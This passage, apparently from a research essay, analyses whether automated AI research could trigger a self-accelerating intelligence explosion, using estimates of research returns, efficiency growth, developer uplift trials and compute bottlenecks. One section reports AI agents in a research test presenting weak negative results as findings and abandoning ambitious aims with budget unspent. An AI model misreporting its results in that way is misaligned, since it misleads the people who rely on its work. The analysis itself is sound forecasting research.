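| Researchers can no longer move on to larger hardware | One study has efficiency doubling every 16 months, another every 9 | 1.7 |
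| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | An assumed distance to those limits | 1.2 |

They express their uncertainty by letting the value range from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, or 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58 per cent of that distribution lies above one, which gives their roughly 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates. The same paper also puts the chance that more than three years of progress fit into less than one year at about 60 per cent, but that estimate depends on further assumptions about the initial speed-up and the limits of software.

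Forethought's 1.2 is close to a full loop gain for automated research on a fixed stock of chips, rather than a return to research as defined here. The second step of the calculation converts efficiency into extra research capacity, which the other two factors, u and c, already account for. Multiplying the 1.2 by u and c would count that effect twice. The figure closest to a return to research is the 1.4 at the top of the table.

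### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

Estimates for language models vary more in how fast efficiency grows than in how fast research effort grows. The best-known figure for efficiency is about threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI describes in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If effort tripled every year, that interval alone would allow returns from 0.5 to 1.5.

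The figure of 2.5 comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed key innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, the innovations accounted for less than tenfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain since 2012. Much of the progress seems to appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues take from the study a rate of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale.

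Two other estimates cover the whole training process, including the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues put growth at 3.5-fold a year in 2025. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, puts it at tenfold and argues that most of the progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms.

The highest estimate in the range comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score. The estimate measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a level of capability that someone has already reached. Doing so may be easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers know what works.

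| Growth in efficiency per year | What it covers | Return if effort doubles yearly | Return if effort triples | Return if effort quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold | Whole training process | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | Whole training process | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
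| 60-fold | Catching up with known capabilities | 5.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Cunningham and colleagues pair the threefold figure with a tripling of effort, which gives a return of exactly one. But the efficiency figure is an average that starts in 2012, while the effort figures describe the boom in AI laboratories since 2022. If effort across the field only doubled each year since 2012, the return would be 1.6. Laboratory staff also work on the whole training process, so dividing growth in pretraining efficiency by growth in all staff understates the return. The tenfold figure avoids this problem, but if much of the gain comes from better data, effort should include laboratories' spending on data, which the formula omits. If that spending grew faster than the other inputs, the return of 2.1 is too high.

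Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares halving times of 8 months from the pretraining study, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 7½ months from the falling prices of open models. The three sources measure different things, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

### Whether historical data can settle the return

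Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistics on existing data won't settle the matter. Counts of papers in one field miss ideas that come from another. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a network design that came largely from computer vision. Counts of one company's staff and chips miss academic research. University inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise the estimated return, but nobody has good records of how much compute universities had. Analysts who use a single average growth rate for output also have to assume that progress was steady, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up.

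Even with better data, the equation might still be wrong. Economists wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In an essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell calls parallelisation a missing parameter in these models. He proposes an equation in which the current level of software limits the immediate progress that extra effort can produce, but this equation is harder to estimate.

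The equation also includes the number of researchers but not the effect of their getting smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two returns, one from running more AI researchers and one from AI taking over tasks that only people could do. In this model, the smaller return determines whether the feedback loop runs away, so a high estimate of the first is not evidence of a runaway if the second is below one.

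Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. Researchers could vary training data and algorithms separately to find out how much progress comes from data. They could also assign compute budgets to research teams at random and compare what the teams discover, or check whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. Compute matters because, on Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, holding it fixed cuts the effective return to about a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below one. They admit that experiments have limits too, since a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model.

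Until someone runs such experiments, forecasters have to work with rough numbers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, but still suggests that AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson calculate that if efficiency first doubles in a month under full automation, even a return as low as 0.7 gives about a 30-fold improvement in just under a year before progress slows. Davidson has similarly defended the Forethought paper on the grounds that an explicit model lets other people put in their own assumptions and see what changes.

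Readers of that paper objected that its formal presentation hides how crude the inputs are. One complained that a 40-page analysis with a simulation looks far more solid than its evidence, which includes guesses from five laboratory employees. The same reader asked why one estimate of the room for improvement was 3- to 30-fold rather than 300-fold or three-million-fold. Davidson agreed that people could easily overestimate the evidence and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecasts. He maintained that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate each input in several ways.

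Both sides are partly right, as the step from 1.4 to 2.8 shows. Its sources gave factors of 1.7 and 2.5, and the authors chose 2. With 1.7, the final estimate is about 1.0 and the chance of acceleration is 51 per cent. With 2.5, the estimate is 1.5 and the chance is 68 per cent. The explicit model makes it easy to see that this one judgement call can move the headline probability by 17 percentage points.

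## Measuring how much better AI adds to AI research

The second of the three factors in the loop gain, the response of research effort to capability, is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it. AI companies and outside researchers publish a good deal about how useful AI is, but nearly all of it reports the size of the uplift, while the loop gain depends on the slope, or how much the uplift grows as models get better.

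Measuring that growth requires a scale for "better". Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index and define capability as the exponential of the score, so that each additional point counts as the same proportional improvement. The slope is then:

u = (ln of later uplift − ln of earlier uplift) / ECI points gained

If a model that scores one point higher raises a team's research effort by 5 per cent, u is about 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for Anthropic, u is the extra research its staff got done because of that upgrade, with the same people, chips and amount of AI use.

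### Trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The result is out of date because developers have long since replaced the tools used in the trial.

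METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time (interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (interval: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The central estimates mean that the two groups worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it.

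The two rounds don't reliably measure how much more AI helped as the tools improved. Relative speed with AI rose from 0.84 to 1.22, or by 45 per cent, but the first number comes from all sixteen developers and the second from only ten, and the interval around the second includes no effect. The control condition had also started to fail. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand, and another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

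METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates and calls the data very weak evidence of its size. This kind of trial also understates how much uplift rises from one round to the next. As models get better, more people refuse to work without them, so the trial understates later uplift more than earlier uplift.

### What workers report

In a survey, people only have to imagine working without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked separately how much longer the same tasks would take without AI (speed) and how much more useful work people produce with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, across three wordings of the value question.

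Gains in speed and value differ because people change what they work on when they have AI. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The speedup for the week is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website may add almost nothing to the research. The gain in value is therefore a closer measure of the gain in research effort than the speedup is.

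This survey also provides a rough estimate of the slope. METR asked about three dates in the same words, and the median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. That is a rise of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second. If models improve by as many points in the second year as in the first, these answers imply that the slope will fall by about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the slope is rising, arguing that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The evidence for both views is weak. The first is a forecast by people with no special knowledge of future models, and the second compares recent models with ones that were useless for research.

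METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the gains reported in its survey. In its 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI.

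The often-quoted fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of 130 people, reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, many of which they chose because AI makes them quick, and so repeat the mistake in the website example. In a separate note on measuring research ability, METR (2026) says the same system card reports that 4 of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. A tool can multiply output without being able to replace anybody, but a fourfold gain is equivalent to three extra colleagues per person, and most of those 18 staff didn't think the model could replace one entry-level researcher.

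### Company records

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These numbers come from records rather than opinions, but they measure only code, which is one part of research. If a researcher spends 30 per cent of the week on coding and AI does all of it instantly, the researcher can do 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much research, however many lines the AI writes.

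Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is broader. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if supervision took no time, handing over 26 per cent of a fixed workload would let the staff do only about 35 per cent more. The gain is smaller if Claude leads some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

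*When AI builds itself* also compares Claude's choices about how to proceed with research to those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This is one of the few published comparisons to cover more than one model generation. Turning it into a slope would require knowing how much more research a team gets done when its decisions are better by that margin.

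The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months. The rise shows that OpenAI found the models worth running on a far larger scale, but it doesn't measure how much they helped its research. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, coding inference must have used 1 per cent of research compute or less at the start, and it may still use only a small part.

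The effect looks smallest in the pace of progress itself, which is the most direct measure of the loop's effect. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace. That doesn't rule out a strong loop, because in the earlier example of delayed effects, even a loop gain of 0.9 would take more than two years to double the pace.

AI companies already hold much of the data that would help measure how much better AI adds to AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen metrics and judge how feasible each one is. They consider two relatively easy to report: how compute is divided among research activities, and compute's share of all research spending. Both can mislead. For example, a laboratory that buys more chips for ordinary experiments raises compute's share of spending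 without automating anything. They also propose software that records how researchers divide their time. This would take more work, partly because of privacy, but it could show whether people are moving from writing code to checking what AI wrote. Anthropic has reported figures on contributor productivity and on AI's role in development but, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), has not proposed a level at which such metrics would trigger limits.

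### Giving agents a whole research question

An agent that could carry out a research project unaided would add to research effort without taking up much of anyone's time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could do this, using questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and open access to the web. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

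The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent. They sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

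Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had their own answer to the question in mind. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because the alternatives have other weaknesses. Benchmarks with automatic scoring don't test the choice of what to investigate. Anonymous peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS ran its process twice on the same papers, about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected the second time. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that were accepted.

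METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes a similar pattern. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse when the work needed strategic judgement.

This means most of AI's contribution still depends on people, who choose the question and notice when an approach has failed. It also means the slope may be very uneven. If the next model's papers score 3 out of 6 and are still rejected, the improvement adds no finished research. A later improvement of the same size could get the papers accepted and add a great deal.

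METR's note covers a narrower kind of research in which every gain counts. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR (2026) counted four recent records that the leaderboard credits to AI agents. METR's new measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on a smaller budget, but less on a larger one.

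To estimate how much human work an improvement takes, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement. It also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record. METR settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement. Agents then started from a record set in March 2026 and spent up to $10,000 over five days on model use and computing. METR re-ran every solution reported as an improvement, because random variation in training time can look like progress.

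GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster, which gives it an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 per cent faster, which gives a horizon of $3,300. These contributions are small compared with the human labour in the whole contest, which METR puts at about $250,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

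Spending more on the same agent doesn't help much. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks quickly until they are bare, and a second copy can't reach any higher, but a better model can. The horizon therefore rises with capability, but a rise from zero to $3,300 can't be expressed as a percentage, so it can't go into the formula for u. The estimate is also sensitive to how much 1 per cent costs people. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000.

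METR's test left out the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder. The company Prime Intellect has since included all three in a related speedrun, with 153 autonomous runs across 18 models. On the scale in its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best run with Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of the gap, compared with 54 per cent for Opus 5 and 82 per cent for Fable 5. So agents are improving quickly at this kind of task. However, these are best results rather than averages, and neither test covers people working with agents, which is how laboratories do most of their research.

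### From uplift to slope

Cunningham and colleagues convert uplift into a slope by comparing two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time could not establish that AI helped engineers at all, so they take the uplift to be one. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. If uplift is now fourfold, then:

u = ln(4)/16 = 1.386/16 = 0.087

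That is about 9 per cent more research effort per point. With a twofold uplift, the top of the range in METR's survey, the slope is ln(2)/16 = 0.043, or about 4 per cent per point. Both are below the calculated 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

The calculation combines an uplift reported for Mythos Preview with a score for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above the starting model, the fourfold figure would give 7 per cent. The table shows that the result also depends on the starting point. Its last column assumes that uplift applies only to human labour and that labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, roughly its share of spending in the earlier OpenAI example.

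| Uplift at the start | Uplift at the end | ECI points gained | Slope if all research speeds up | Slope if only labour does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 8.7 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 4.3 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| 1.3 | 4 | 16 | 7.0 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 1.3 | 2 | 16 | 2.7 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 1.4 | 4 | 6 | 17.5 per cent | 5.8 per cent |

The figures of 9 and 4 per cent are probably both too high. They rest on self-reports, which METR has shown can be far off. They also treat people's productivity as the whole of research, but a laboratory needs chips for experiments too. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. (This correction would go too far if respondents had already allowed for time spent waiting for experiments.) Some of the uplift in these before-and-after comparisons also came from people using AI more, rather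 than from better models.

Time spent on review lowers the slope further. Suppose a researcher used to spend 70 per cent of the week producing work and 30 per cent checking it. If AI makes production ten times as fast and checking takes as long as before, output rises to 1/(0.07 + 0.30) = 2.7 times the old level. If the next model doubles the speed of production again, output rises only to 3.0 times the old level, a gain of 10 per cent. The uplift is large in both cases, but the slope is now small. Chan and colleagues warn that automated researchers could produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review, and that people may find AI's errors harder to spot. Either would make checking take longer, while AI that checked work reliably would shorten it.

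The true slope could also be higher, partly because workers' self-reported productivity doesn't include what agents do on their own. More importantly, an average over 16 points can hide a recent jump. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.4 over the first ten points and from 1.4 to 4 over the last six, the average slope would still be 9 per cent, but the slope over the last six points would be 17.5 per cent, as in the table's bottom row. Data from two dates aren't enough to distinguish this from a steady rise.

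Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method that doesn't use self-reports. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to AI inference by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the current one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI. If compute were two-thirds of research spending and inference took 10 per cent of that compute, the slope would be 1 to 2 per cent per point. If inference took half of all research spending, the slope would be 7.5 to 15 per cent per point.

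No company publishes that share. The 2023 estimates are old and combine two studies that used different tasks and models. Like the earlier use of spending shares, the formula relies on laboratories allocating their budgets well. That is hard to believe while their use of inference is changing so fast. Still, the formula suggests that the slope was tiny until recently and has risen with the share.

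### Assigning teams to different model generations

Cunningham and colleagues would most like data from a randomised trial that measures the productivity gained from extra capability. A laboratory could run one by randomly assigning successive model generations to its research teams. Every team would keep the same staff, the same compute for experiments and the same compute for running AI. After three months, judges who didn't know which model a team had used would rate its results, or engineers would measure how much training compute its new methods saved. The slope is the difference in the logarithm of output divided by the difference in ECI points.

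The required size depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose that a team's quarterly output typically varies by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction for reasons unrelated to AI, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms. Suppose also that we want to tell a slope of 9 per cent from one of 15 per cent, with two standard errors between them.

| Difference between the two models | Teams needed with each model |
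|---|---|
| 1 ECI point | About 560 |
| 4 ECI points | About 35 |
| 8 ECI points | About 9 |

No real laboratory, therefore, has enough teams to compare one release with the next. Comparing models eight points apart takes few teams, but it averages over a long stretch of progress and could miss a recent rise in the slope. Four points is a reasonable compromise. If each team used both models in turn, 35 teams would be enough, and fewer if some teams are consistently better than others. The order in which each team uses the models would also have to be random, because a team that switches back to the weaker model still has code and ideas from the better one.

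METR's experience with developers suggests that some researchers would resent having to use the older model. They would probably resent it less than having no AI at all, so this trial would be easier to sustain than the ones METR ran. Teams also share code, so improvements made with the newer model would reach the comparison group and make the measured slope too small. Chan and colleagues rate trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together as moderately feasible, with recruiting skilled participants as a main cost. A laboratory already employs the participants, but it would have to accept slower work from half of its teams for a few months.

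A company that introduces a new model internally could instead choose at random which teams get it first. Making the other teams wait a few weeks would do little harm, and although each release would give only a noisy estimate, the company could pool the results of many. Observational data are even easier to collect. Epoch AI has assembled 7,524 merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026, and focuses on 41 regular collaborators. Researchers can use records like these to follow the same engineers through several model releases. But everyone gets a new public model at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the work is software engineering rather than research.

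Researchers can repeat fixed tasks such as the NanoGPT speedrun dozens of times with every new model. But a developer may have trained its model on the task, and METR found signs of this when it started agents from an older record. METR also recommends surveying managers, who it thinks may judge the value of their employees' work with less bias than the employees do. It plans to ask the same people its own survey questions again, which would at least show whether their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 matches what they report then. To find out what AI access is worth to people, METR suggests asking how much money they would accept to lose it for a month, and then taking it away from some of them.

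## Testing whether compute and data limit software progress

As its software gets more efficient, a laboratory with automated researchers can run more of them on the same chips, but it doesn't gain chips for testing their ideas. If every idea needs a test, extra researchers mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas, and each further gain in AI adds less to research effort. This is the compute objection to a runaway loop in software alone, and its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute for experiments.

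### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is combined human and AI labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is one, the outer exponent would divide by zero, so the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

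Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30. If σ is 1, it rises to √100, or 10. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. In this last case, more labour can only shrink the second term in the denominator towards zero, so effort can never exceed 2.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling on effort | Effect of a further 1 per cent of labour |
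|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | None | 0.91 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | None | 0.50 per cent |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | 0.24 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.01 per cent |

The last column matters most for the loop gain. As its values shrink, the response of research effort to capability, u, also shrinks, because better AI raises research effort mainly by adding labour. A σ below one can still allow a lot of progress. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level.

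In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive what a runaway would require if AI fully replaced human researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed. In the earlier notation, e is the effect of effort on the pace of progress, and s is the effect of existing efficiency on that pace.

| σ | Condition for runaway |
|---|---|
| Above one | s + e > 1 |
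| Exactly one | s + (1 − γ) × e > 1 |
| Below one | s > 1 |

With s at 0.2 and e at 0.9, the first sum is 1.1, which exceeds the threshold of one. The second sum, with equal weights, is 0.65, which is too low. When σ is below one, only s counts, so s alone would have to exceed one. That would mean progress accelerated even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two opposite estimates from the same firms

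Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs uses more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If wages double relative to the price of compute, σ is 2 if the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, and 0.5 if it uses 1.4 times as much.

From 27 yearly observations, they estimated a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then measured compute in frontier experiments, meaning test runs comparable in size to the company's largest training runs, and estimated a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

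An invented example produces the same split. Over several years, the price of computation falls to a tenth while staff and wages stay the same. The laboratory's research compute and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold. If the input is measured as raw compute, labour has become ten times as expensive relative to compute, and the laboratory uses a hundred times as much compute per employee. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2. If the input is measured as frontier experiments, each one costs ten times as much, because it needs a hundred times the computation at a tenth of the price. The number of experiments per employee hasn't changed despite the higher price, so σ is zero.

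The raw-compute version uses better data, but one result favours the other version. If the raw-compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely.

The weakest input is research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. If research compute in the invented example had grown only tenfold while the largest training run grew a hundredfold, compute per employee would have risen tenfold and frontier experiments per employee would have fallen tenfold. Both methods would then give a σ of one, so their disagreement depends on how the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time, which nobody has recorded.

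Even the 2024 ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10 per cent. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, although the two sources may define research and training differently. Similar estimates exist for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. Such a large share suggests that laboratories find experiments valuable at their current mix of inputs, but it doesn't measure how well labour could replace experiments.

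Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the substitution findings "inconclusive". They add that it's unclear whether researchers need more compute for experiments as training runs grow.

### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Tom Davidson responded to the compute objection in an April 2025 essay, arguing that economists have estimated σ in ordinary industries, where the ratio of labour to machinery changes modestly, whereas automated research could multiply labour by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to apply those estimates to AI, but it doesn't give reason to expect a higher σ, because labour may become a worse substitute for compute at extreme ratios.

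Davidson also expects plentiful, capable researchers to get more from each unit of compute by choosing experiments carefully, running them at a smaller scale and stopping failures early. Past inventions give this some support. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the improvements needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips.

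These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. Barnett also found that the compute per improvement, where it wasn't negligible, rose about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers may have used more compute just because they had more. If they needed the extra compute, a fixed stock of chips would support only a sixteenth as many such projects after three years.

Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. The proportions were wrong, partly because their models were too small, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them with the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction increased efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 training budgets, assuming developers had followed the old rule.

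Even reliable small experiments might not cause a runaway. If a run at a thousandth of the frontier's size predicts the result of a full one, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many useful tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, a fixed advantage like this speeds up research without changing the condition for runaway. For a runaway, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs. More efficient algorithms don't help in that version either, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier run by the same factor.

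Davidson also argues from history that if progress depended on experiments near the frontier, it should have slowed as the cost of each one rose sharply, yet algorithms kept improving. But nobody has counted these experiments. Measured progress may also have stayed steady because training runs kept growing, which would support the objection instead.

Davidson also points out that there may be several routes to better AI, and a laboratory needs only one that takes little compute. Nine of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue took negligible compute to develop. However, several of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and researchers still needed many chips at once to test them at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that, among the algorithms it examined, the most valuable advances tended to depend on compute. So routes that need little compute exist, but they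 seem to have produced smaller gains so far.

### How capability responds to efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues set c, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, at about 6.5. This is the slope they found in Epoch AI's data when they compared models' ECI scores with the natural logarithm of their training compute. At that slope, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15.

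The 15 per cent threshold for u comes from this number. With a return to research of one, the loop gain is 1 × u × 6.5, which exceeds one when u exceeds 1/6.5, or 0.154.

The slope measures the response to compute, but the loop depends on the response to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the two are interchangeable. If better algorithms did only half as much for capability as extra compute, c would be 3.25 and the threshold for u would rise to 31 per cent. The comparison across models may also overstate the response to compute. Larger models are often newer and have better algorithms and data, so a simple comparison would include the effect of those improvements in the response to compute.

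### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence against treating algorithms and compute as interchangeable. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the trend gives a ratio of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, even an early Transformer that followed Kaplan's rule would have had a 352-fold advantage.

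By this estimate, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains that the study could reconstruct up to 2023. These gains grow with the size of the training run, even without new inventions. However, the largest ratios are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters and are sensitive to the slope fitted to the LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow their gap with Transformers.

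Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the older design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models with the same modern design. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. A correct estimate of algorithmic progress over a decade could therefore be a poor guide to how fast a laboratory can improve on its current methods.

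Cunningham and colleagues show the consequence for the loop with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 20 leaves C at 100 because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 then raises C to 400.

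The usual way of estimating c, which measures how capability responds to compute and assumes that it responds to algorithms in the same way, fails in this example. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T squared, so 1 per cent more compute raises it by 2 per cent, but 1 per cent better algorithms do not raise it at all. The usual method would give c as 2, when both c and the loop gain are zero.

Real algorithms aren't this extreme. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute budgets, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when measured at growing budgets, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed budget of 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to Transformers,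 so progress at a fixed scale has otherwise been much slower.

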